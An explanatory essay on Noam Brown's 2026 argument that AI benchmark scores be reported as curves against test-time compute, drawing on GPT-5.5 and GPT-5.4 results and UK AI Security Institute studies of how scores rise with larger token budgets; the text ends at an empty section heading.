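# Noam Brown's case for plotting AI benchmark performance against test-time compute

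## The June 2026 proposal and the ideas behind it

Test-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses while working on a task. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, an essay published on June 8, 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that a modern language model's score on a test depends on how much of this compute it uses. A model can do more with $10,000 of compute than with $10, so he argues that anyone reporting scores should plot them against test-time compute, measured in tokens, money or time. The immediate reason for the essay was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which looked only slightly better than GPT-5.4 in the table of scores published with its release.

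Brown recommends that laboratories publish a new model's results as curves, with performance on the vertical axis and test-time compute on the horizontal axis. He thinks benchmark makers should revise their tests for models that can use a great deal of compute, either by setting a budget or by reporting results across a range of budgets. He also recommends that safety policies, the documents in which laboratories set out how they test for dangerous abilities before a release, allow for users who spend heavily on compute. In his abstract for a conference talk of the same title, he writes that benchmarks and safety frameworks have to catch up with "realistic high-compute use."

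Brown came to test-time compute through work on game-playing AI. At Carnegie Mellon University, Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, Brown's doctoral adviser, built Libratus, which in 2017 became the first program to beat top players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, according to Meta Research's *Q&A with 2019 Innovator Under 35 Noam Brown* (2019). A second poker program, Pluribus, followed in 2019, and Fortune (2019) reported that it beat players including two World Series of Poker Main Event champions. At Meta, Brown worked on CICERO, which Brown's website describes as the first AI to reach human-level performance in the strategy game Diplomacy. At OpenAI, Brown became one of the main contributors to o1, the company's first reasoning model, and by September 2026 was working on systems of many cooperating models, according to Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

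### What a model spends on a task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One common example is the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing it with rival models on a dozen or so benchmarks, with a single number in each cell. Brown calls this table the benchmark grid.

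Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. A model produces tokens one at a time, and each takes some computation, so the number of tokens is the usual measure of how much computation a model used. Early chat models began their answers immediately and used little. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is working text that may be far longer than the answer. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the habits found in successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one fails, all of which takes tokens. In the conversation with Patel, Brown compares this to a student having either five minutes or five hours for the SAT.

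Many reasoning models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that tells the model roughly how long to think. It is less precise than a budget, which caps the tokens, money or time a model can use on one attempt in an evaluation. Two models at their highest effort setting can use quite different amounts. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast interview about the essay, Brown says that GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer than GPT-5.5 when both are set to maximum.

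Users can also raise the spending from outside the model with a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, manages its memory or combines several runs. A simple scaffold runs the model five times and asks a judge, which may be another model, to pick the best answer. Brown gave No Priors a more ambitious example. In the spring of 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. Other people then found that they could get GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, to produce the disproof. They asked it to list possible lines of attack, told it to explore a promising one further, and repeated this until it succeeded. Brown pointed out that nobody had to know the promising line in advance. A general scaffold could have the model list strategies and then investigate every one, at a much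 higher cost.

Extra compute can go into one long attempt (serial scaling) or many separate ones (parallel scaling). In serial scaling, each new token can build on everything before it, which gives the reasoning depth, but the user has to wait for the whole attempt. Parallel attempts run side by side, so the answer comes sooner. However, Liu notes in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a write-up of a lecture by Brown, that repeated attempts by the same model tend to resemble one another and may all make the same mistake. Parallel scaling also needs a way to turn many answers into one. Consensus takes the most common answer, while best-of-N generates N answers and uses a verifier or scoring model to choose one.

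OpenAI's figures for o1 show how much this can matter. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. A version of o1 with further training in programming also took the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It wrote many candidate programs for each problem, used a selection procedure to choose 50, and scored 213 points. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the same model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

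A newer and much larger form of parallel scaling uses agents that divide up a problem and pass results to each other. Patel reports that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 took 10,000 agents 88 hours and 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million tokens per agent. Brown explained that a single agent would use its tokens more efficiently, because it would have the whole context, but that nobody wants to wait years for it to finish.

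### From poker to o1

The idea of using more compute at the moment of decision is older than language models. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) recalls an annual competition between research groups' poker programs that turned into a contest of scaling up models. In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon group played its program Claudico against four leading professionals over 80,000 hands. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and the usual unit for winnings). Two years later Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands.

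In *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown singles out new methods for real-time planning among the advances behind Libratus. A poker program without planning looks up its moves in a strategy computed beforehand, which has to be coarse because the full game is far too large to solve in detail. A program that plans can stop in the middle of a hand and work out a finer strategy for the rest of it. This is harder in poker than in chess because the opponent's cards are hidden, so the program can't just search forward from a known position. It also has to reason about what each side might hold and believe.

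Go was a second precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network that proposes moves with a search that examines where those moves lead, and it played far better than the network alone. Liu records, as one of the lecture's main historical lessons, that search during play can turn a good predictor of moves into a much stronger decision maker.

Language models had nothing comparable for several years. In Imbue's February 2023 podcast *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown observed that laboratories were scaling up training while the computation used to produce an answer stayed fixed. The methods from poker and Go each worked only for their own game. Brown said that whoever found "a truly general way" to use extra computation at inference time could expect huge gains.

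Some partial methods already existed. In 2022, researchers showed that models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Consensus, which means taking the most common of many answers, also helped. The Stanford slides cite Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, whose score on the MATH benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with consensus, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples.

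OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, with two charts near the top of the page. One plotted accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against test-time compute, and accuracy rose steadily in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so equal steps along them multiply compute by the same factor. If going from 1 unit to 10 adds a certain number of percentage points, going from 10 to 100 adds about the same number again but takes ten times as much additional compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a commentary on o1 and its successor o3, likewise describes accuracy as rising at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute. The test-time chart is the direct precursor of the plots Brown now wants from everyone. Yet the same announcement also compared o1 with the older GPT-4o in the traditional way, benchmark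 by benchmark, with o1 at its maximal compute setting unless OpenAI noted otherwise.

In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview, Brown said nobody had done this with GPT-2 because a model has to be fairly capable before extra thinking helps it. A pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years will still play badly. He also named two obstacles to pushing further: longer thinking costs more, and it takes more time, so a model that thinks for three weeks needs at least three weeks to evaluate. Thinking times nonetheless grew. According to the Stanford slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and scaffolded systems in 2026 for days or weeks.

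### How Brown built the argument in public

Brown had presented most of the essay's content before June. On April 26, 2026, he gave a half-hour invited talk at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The programme lists the talk as *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, 2026), nearly the same title as the essay's. The Stanford slides, from a course held the same year, cover the history of poker, Go and o1, followed by a call to "rethink AI in an era of large-scale test-time compute". They then include two slides on GPT-5.5, the proposal to plot score against compute or time, and a complaint that safety evaluations run on small budgets. They also contain an argument for expensive runs that has little to do with fair comparison. A capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so a laboratory that pays for it now can see it before the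 price falls.

On May 20 Brown spoke with Francois Chaubard for ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning benchmarks. In the edited version, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, Brown traced the trouble with single scores to the discovery that prompting for a chain of thought improves results, and called using such scores "kind of silly" now that reasoning models exist. Brown also credited ARC Prize with moving early to charts with compute or cost on the horizontal axis.

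In the No Priors interview, released on June 26 after the essay, Brown gave some of his reasons for writing it. One was that people were sceptical of GPT-5.5 for the first few hours, until they had tried it. Another was that a developer can make a product look better on paper by wrapping several runs in a scaffold and reporting the higher score without mentioning the extra compute. Brown had also raised the matter with other researchers, who agreed that a compute axis made sense but kept publishing the grid because everybody expects one.

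Brown also limited the claim in that interview. Someone who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born, and can't look it up, will do no better after a week of thought than after a few seconds, and the same is true of a model. Sudoku is at the other extreme. Even random guessing eventually solves it, because anyone can check a filled grid against the rules. Brown places all benchmarks somewhere between these extremes. The argument returned in a July 2026 talk at ICML, another of the field's main conferences.

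### The argument in five premises

Laid out in order, Brown's case runs as follows.

1. On many benchmarks a model's score depends on its budget. A longer chain of thought can raise the score, and so can a scaffold that combines more runs.

2. The scores that stand side by side in a benchmark grid come from different budgets. Models differ in how long they think at the same effort setting, and nothing in the grid corrects for it.

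3. Evaluators can't solve this by letting every model run until it reaches its plateau, the part of the curve where more compute no longer raises the score noticeably. On some benchmarks, Brown says, a well-scaffolded recent model goes on improving for weeks, which is longer than anyone can reasonably test.

4. A single score with no budget attached therefore misleads people who compare models. A performance curve, which gives the score as a function of test-time compute, is better. Where a curve is impractical, evaluators should at least hold the models to a common, stated budget.

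5. Decisions about safety inherit the problem. Laboratories test for dangerous abilities with evaluations of the same kind, and a model that falls short of a capability threshold (the level of ability at which a safety policy demands extra safeguards) on a small budget might cross it on a large one. This applies even when a laboratory is testing only one model and comparing it with nothing.

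## Comparing models at equal budgets: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 23, 2026) has a grid of nine benchmarks near the top. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 on all nine, but the median lead is 3.7 percentage points and the smallest is 1. The results below are a selection from that grid and the longer tables further down the page.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
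| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing reported problems in real software | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| GDPval | Professional work from 44 occupations | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| CyberGym | Cybersecurity | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Capture-the-flag (OpenAI's own set) | Hacking exercises | 83.7% | 88.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Multi-step work at a command line | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 73.3% | 85.0% |
| Graphwalks BFS, 1 million tokens | Tracing links through a very long text | 9.4% | 45.4% |

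"Only slightly better" fits most of the grid, but the difference in the last two rows is harder to dismiss.

Some people stayed sceptical for longer than the few hours Brown remembers. In a later Hacker News thread on the price of GPT-5.5, one commenter called the model "incremental progress with a massive up charge". Another saw a clear difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at their highest settings.

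OpenAI ran its GPT models at xhigh, the highest effort setting, but their budgets still differed. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on three coding benchmarks while using fewer tokens, but the grid has no column for tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, measured token use on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks. GPT-5.5 at xhigh used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 and scored 3 points higher than the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that had been tied for first.

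### How a large lead can look small

In an invented example, an old model scores 50 + 10 log₁₀(x) and a new one scores 60 + 10 log₁₀(x), where x is the number of tokens the model uses on a task, in millions. Each model gains ten points whenever its tokens increase tenfold. At their maximum settings, the old model uses 100 million tokens and the new one uses 20 million.

| Tokens per task | Old model | New model |
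|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 60 |
| 10 million | 60 | 70 |
| 20 million | 63 | 73 (maximum setting) |
| 100 million | 70 (maximum setting) | – |

A benchmark grid would show 70 for the old model and 73 for the new one, a gap of 3. At any equal budget the gap is 10, and the new model reaches 70 with a tenth of the tokens the old model used. The old model gained the other 7 points by using five times as many tokens as the new one, since 10 log₁₀(5) is about 7.

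For two parallel curves like these, the gap at equal budgets is the gap in the grid plus the slope times the logarithm of the ratio of tokens. We can make a rough guess at the real case by assuming that the Intelligence Index also rises by ten points per tenfold increase in tokens, a slope taken from the invented example rather than from any measurement. GPT-5.4 used about 1.7 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so the correction would add 2.2 points to GPT-5.5's lead, raising it from 3 to a little over 5. This would change the comparison only modestly. The correction would be large only if the curve were steep or the models differed greatly in how many tokens they used.

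People often ask Brown why GPT-5.5 can't simply be given as much thinking time as GPT-5.4. It can, but that would compare the models at only one equal budget, the one GPT-5.4's settings happen to produce, and someone would still have to justify choosing that budget.

The same curves also show how much test-time compute each model needs to reach a given score. *The Cost Of Intelligence Isn’t Going Up, Your Expectations Are* (Fabisevich, 2026) makes this comparison by charting both models at five effort settings. GPT-5.5 at medium scored higher than GPT-5.4 at xhigh and used far fewer tokens.

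### The cybersecurity evidence

Brown's essay illustrates the case with two plots of cybersecurity results from different evaluations, which weakens the demonstration. Evaluations differ in their tasks, tools and scoring, so if GPT-5.5's lead looks larger in one plot than in the other, some of the difference may not be due to compute. A cleaner test would present the same runs from one evaluation both ways.

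OpenAI also compared the two models in the system card, the safety document it published with GPT-5.5. One test was a cyber range, a set of 15 simulated networks for the model to attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 14 and GPT-5.4 on 11, with a single success in 16 tries counting as a pass. The results table gives no token counts. OpenAI attributes the improvement to GPT-5.5's persistence. A persistent model may well work for longer, so this result can't show that GPT-5.5 does more with the same budget.

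The security company Irregular came closer to an equal-budget comparison. On its test of long attacks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts on average and GPT-5.4 in 9%, while the average cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. The success rate rose by a similar factor, so an attempt probably cost roughly the same with either model. This suggests a large gain at about equal cost, though the inference is rough and relies on averages over 11 challenges in a single evaluation.

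The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its shorter cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the expert-level ones at the first attempt, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were about 16 and 19 points, so the ranges overlap. Using the budget to explain why this 14-point lead is larger than the 2.8-point lead on CyberGym would repeat the flaw in Brown's pair of plots. A shared cap also doesn't guarantee that the models use the same number of tokens, because a model can stop well before it reaches the cap.

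### Best of five, votes and routers

The same accounting applies to scaffolds. Suppose the new model in the invented example scores 66 when it works for 4 million tokens. Its developer runs it five times, has a judge pick the best answer, and reports a score of 70. In a grid, that is a four-point improvement. But the five runs used 20 million tokens in total, and a single run of that length scores 73. At equal compute, the scaffold scores three points lower than the model on its own, even without counting the judge's tokens.

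The UK institute also counted how many expert-level tasks each model solved in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%. GPT-5.5 solved only 66.7% at the first attempt, so a table comparing that figure with GPT-5.4's five-attempt result would put the older model ahead.

Repeated attempts also help less than they would if each attempt were independent and every task equally hard. With a two-in-three chance on every task at every attempt, GPT-5.5 would then solve 1 − (1/3)⁵ of the tasks within five attempts, or 99.6%, but it solved 90.5%. Some tasks are harder than others, and a model that has failed four times at a hard one will probably fail again.

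Routers raise a similar issue. They send each part of a job to whichever model seems to suit it, or put the same question to several models and take a vote. Brown told No Priors that a vote among models may well beat any one of them, but he wasn't sure it would still win if one of those models got all the compute and used it to reason for longer. Even a win at equal compute might be small or fragile, or might come from tuning the router to particular benchmarks, with little benefit in real use.

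In his Stanford slides, Brown calls best-of-N and consensus "less compute-efficient" than one long chain of thought. This seems plausible as a general rule, but there are exceptions. If one long run has stopped making progress, starting over may be a better use of the next million tokens. A scaffold also does well when wrong answers are easy to spot, as in hacking exercises where success produces a secret string. Different models may make different mistakes, which a vote among them can correct. And a router can save money by giving the easy parts of a job to a cheap model, so it might win at equal cost without solving anything that the best model couldn't. Systems that mix models have to be compared by money or computation rather than tokens, because a small model's tokens cost less to produce than a large model's.

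### When the curves cross

Equal-budget comparisons are easy to read when one model's curve lies above the other's at every budget. In replies to Brown's essay, some readers objected that curves can cross. In another invented example, model A scores 60 + 5 log₁₀(x) and model B scores 50 + 10 log₁₀(x), with x again in millions of tokens. At 1 million tokens, A leads by 60 to 50. At 100 million, both score 70, and at a billion, B leads by 80 to 75. This might happen if A started with more knowledge and B were better at finding its own mistakes.

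This is a bigger problem for Brown's fallback, a single stated budget, than for his main proposal, the full curve. An evaluator would rank A first at 10 million tokens and B first at a billion, and each ranking would be correct for its budget. Full curves would show where B overtakes A, if the evaluator ran both models at large enough budgets to reach that point.

Whether GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 is better value may depend on the effort setting. languid-photic's leaderboard has several agents write code to the same specification and ranks them by how well their work holds up in review. When the ratings were plotted against the full cost of each task, GPT-5.5 was worth its price only at xhigh, and GPT-5.4 was slightly better value at lower settings. One reader found it odd that GPT-5.4 was rated higher at the high setting than at xhigh. Another pointed to a different benchmark, on which GPT-5.5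 at low effort beat GPT-5.4 at medium for 82% of the cost. The tasks differ, so both results could be correct, and neither is strong evidence about the models in general.

In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.5 with tools scored 52.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 52.1%. OpenAI also sells more expensive Pro versions for harder problems, and there the older model scored higher, with 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro. That 1.5-point difference could easily be noise.

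### Better at what?

If the curves cross, "the better model" may mean the one that is better at its maximum, at a given price, or for a given user.

The grid comes closest to measuring the most a model can do, which matters to someone like a mathematician with one important problem, who may not care what the answer costs. A large budget can't always make up for a lack of ability. Brown asked recent models to invent a poker algorithm better than any published one, and they failed however long they had, though he allows that a more elaborate scaffold might have helped. But the highest effort setting is only the most a model will do by itself. Users with a scaffold can go far beyond it, so the grid gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

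GPT-5.5's lead is less clear when price is taken into account. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, notes that OpenAI doubled the price per million tokens, from $15 to $30 for output and from $2.50 to $5 for input. In the first invented example, a doubled price would cut the new model's lead from 10 points at equal tokens to 7 at equal cost. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 cost about 20% more than its predecessor to run on the Intelligence Index, which is consistent with twice the price and 40% fewer tokens. With the same borrowed slope as before, its 3-point lead would shrink to about 2 at equal cost, compared with 5 at equal tokens. An equal-token comparison therefore favours GPT-5.5, and Brown works for the company that sells it. Irregular's results favour GPT-5.5 even on cost, so the comparison seems to depend heavily on the task. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that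 covers the AI industry, argues that buyers should consider the cost per completed task rather than the cost per token.

Even the average cost of a task may be the wrong number for a particular user. Summerville looked at customers of OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, who had switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Their costs rose by 49% to 92%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* breaks the change down by request length. GPT-5.5's replies were 19% to 34% shorter than GPT-5.4's for inputs of more than 10,000 tokens, 52% longer for inputs of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, and about the same length for shorter inputs. So shorter replies offset some of the price increase for somebody who sends whole code repositories, while somebody who asks short questions pays nearly double.

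Those figures are per request, and a commenter in languid-photic's thread pointed out that a stronger model may need fewer requests to finish a job, so the increase per job could be smaller than 49%. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 produces each token as fast as GPT-5.4 did, so it answers sooner when it uses fewer tokens. EdgeBench also compares the two models by elapsed time. Brown told No Priors that most people work best by going back and forth quickly with a model, and that waiting a week for a reply isn't practical. For them, the low-budget end of the curve matters most, regardless of which model performs better after 100 million tokens.

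## How scores change when evaluators raise the budget

Brown's first premise is that a model's score depends on its budget. The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 fit this premise, but they were not collected to test it. The main controlled test is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), in which researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave recent models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The study included GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5, so it tests the premise in general but can't settle Brown's leading example.

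The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems) and HealthBench, where a judge model grades answers to medical questions against physician-written rubrics. The researchers left out HLE's multiple-choice questions because a model with many tries could guess the answers. They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks: a suite of 71 capture-the-flag exercises and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. This brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

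Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on HLE to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and were 50 and 100 million on the two cyber benchmarks. These totals include both what the model reads and what it writes. When a run's context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model so the run could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In the condition with correctness feedback, it was told whether each answer was right, and the run stopped at the first fully correct one. In the other condition, it was told only that its answer had been saved. A run also stopped if a judge model classified at least three submissions in a row as the same answer. On the five main benchmarks, each model ran five times on every task in each condition.

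The performance curves come from these long runs. For run i, let sᵢ be the final credited score, which is 1 if any submission was right and 0 otherwise (on HealthBench, it is the highest score of any submission). Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. Then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, it gives the share of runs that have produced a right answer by t tokens. If three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, the curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. One set of long runs gives the whole curve, which saves a lot of money. This method assumes that a model capped at 1 million tokens would work the same way as it does in the first 1 million tokens of a 10-million-token run.

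### From typical budgets to larger ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each raised budget with the score at a budget typical of published evaluations. When published evaluations limited time or turns but not tokens, McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens their own runs had used by that limit. The gains below are averages over models and both feedback conditions, in percentage points (for HealthBench, points on its own scale). The last column, added here for comparison, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

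| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

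The premise that scores rise with the budget clearly holds on FrontierMath and HLE but hardly at all on HealthBench. On the first two, the spread in gains across models is almost as large as the average gain, so some models gained a great deal and others very little. The study also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain there is about one and a half problems.

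Terminal-Bench's gain looks negligible, but its budget rose by only 37%, because the researchers measured from the top of the range of typical budgets where one exists. Per tenfold increase in budget, its gain was nearly as large as FrontierMath's, though that estimate is rough because it comes from a short stretch of the curve.

The choice of starting point also explains why the institute's publications seem inconsistent. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 post about this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. It measures from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the paper starts from 7.3 million on one benchmark and 16 million on the other. The 25% is probably a relative increase as well. The post reports about 22% for HLE, which can't be percentage points if the runs are the same, because the score rose only 11.9 points in total from 64,000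 tokens. With final scores of around 66% on the software benchmarks, a 25% relative gain would be about 13 points.

For Terminal-Bench, the lower starting point is closer to normal practice. Its tasks have time limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. The figure of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest limit, but the median limit is only 15 minutes. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of the benchmark were timeouts. Two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 differed by 20 points under the normal limits, and the gap closed when both had more time. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. So the slower scaffold had scored lower mainly because it ran out of time. The same could be true of models. GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, so if OpenAI kept the default limits, some of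 GPT-5.5's 7.6-point lead on Terminal-Bench may come from finishing in time.

Time limits can matter even more when a task requires experiments. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new tasks for another model, and the tasks have to be neither too easy nor too hard for it. Raising the limit from 45 minutes to 180 lifted the score of one agent, kimi-k3, from 0.184 to 0.541. To find out how hard a draft is, an agent has to run the other model on it and look at the pass rate before revising, and 45 minutes leaves little time for that. The result covers one agent on 24 tasks, and the two sets of runs also differed in a few other ways.

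### Late successes in cybersecurity

AISI had already reported large effects from raising the budget in its March 2026 paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private test collections on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

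Both older and newer models gained from the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. According to AISI, earlier models tended to lose track of where they were or fail to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly prolonged their failed attempts.

AISI acknowledges that its March study covers only cybersecurity, and that the samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget but too small to give precise success rates. AISI also could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold, which summarised old context so that long runs could continue. But older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

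The July post attributes the late successes to task length. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, and millions on a task that takes an hour. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The largest caps in the study by McFadyen and colleagues may already be low for the newest systems. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), published in August, mentions evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens.

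### Reach, reliability and efficiency

If GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.4 only in doing the same work with fewer tokens, its curve on a logarithmic axis would be GPT-5.4's curve moved to the left, and GPT-5.4 could always match it by using more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by dividing the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

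For each benchmark, they fitted a regression of each quantity on the model's release date and the task's difficulty. They scaled the dates so that the oldest and newest models are 1 apart. A coefficient of 0.25 for reach therefore means that, on tasks of average difficulty, the newest model is 25 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have the task within reach. The efficiency coefficients are in powers of ten, so −0.30 would mean that the newest model uses about half as many tokens as the oldest.

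| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency (change in tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +0.49 | +0.22 | −0.60 (75% fewer) |
| Terminal-Bench | +0.25 | +0.15 | −0.17 (33% fewer) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.04 | +0.10 | −0.09 (19% fewer) |
| FrontierMath | +0.63 | +0.61 | no clear change |
| HLE | +0.19 | +0.22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +0.10 | no clear change | −0.29 (49% fewer) |

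Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. The researchers conclude that newer models have improved mainly in reach and reliability. This is fair if it means that reach and reliability improved on more benchmarks than efficiency did, but harder to defend if it means that they improved by more. Probabilities and token counts have no common unit, and the 75% reduction in tokens on capture-the-flag exercises is large.

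Newer models also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens, and this could hide savings on easier ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only the tasks that every model could solve. The same four benchmarks still showed savings, of 60% on capture-the-flag and between 22% and 39% on the others. HLE again showed none. FrontierMath had only four problems that every model could solve, too few for the check.

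Reach and efficiency also overlap. A model that uses fewer tokens finishes more tasks before it hits the cap, and this counts as reach. On Terminal-Bench the overlap could be considerable, since 13% of runs with feedback ended because the tokens ran out and 21% because the model kept repeating itself. On FrontierMath the figures were 5% and 30%. In most failed runs there, the model got stuck with tokens to spare, so a larger budget would not have saved many of them. This makes FrontierMath the best evidence that newer models can solve problems older ones can't, at least in this scaffold. However, it has only 12 problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

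If the finding holds, it strengthens Brown's case for plotting whole curves. "The same score for 40% fewer tokens" fully describes progress only when both models can reach that score, and on hard tasks the older model may never reach it.

The July post goes further and presents it as a general result that newer models gain more from extra compute. The paper supports this on about half of the benchmarks. The researchers measured the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each model's release date and the slope of its curve once it had started to solve tasks. The correlation was 0.94 for capture-the-flag and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but only 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero for HLE and HealthBench. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

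### Does one right answer make a run a success?

A run in this study counts as solved if any of its submissions was right, so the curve can never fall. A model that finds the right answer, then rejects it and submits five wrong ones, keeps full credit. Longer runs also contain more submissions, so the rule favors the runs whose value is in question. If a model gives a patient six different diagnoses and one is right, the patient still doesn't know which one to act on.

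From the first submission to the best level reached, scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on HLE.

McFadyen and colleagues checked this by rescoring the runs without feedback, counting only the first submission or only the last. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, which they attribute to models keeping a right answer once they found it. That explanation fits scoring by the last submission but is harder to reconcile with scoring by the first, because repeated submission without feedback had added 12.7 points on that benchmark. The findings on serial and parallel scaling were the same under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the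 best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The scoring rule probably didn't create the overall pattern, but it does make the curves too high for anyone who can't check answers. A hacker can tell when a password has worked, and a programmer with good tests can discard whatever fails them, so one success in a long run is enough for them. Doctors and historians usually have no comparable way to check an answer.

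Repeated submission can also exploit an unreliable grader, since a wrong answer may be accepted on the tenth try. The researchers ruled this out for HLE by having two stronger models regrade a sample, which showed that the original judge had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. HealthBench grades were much noisier. The researchers found errors in both directions about equally often and argue that they cancel out on average. But the study credits each run with its highest grade, and the highest of several noisy grades tends to be too high even when the noise is symmetric. Some of HealthBench's 14-point gain from resubmission may therefore be grading error.

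### The same tokens, arranged differently

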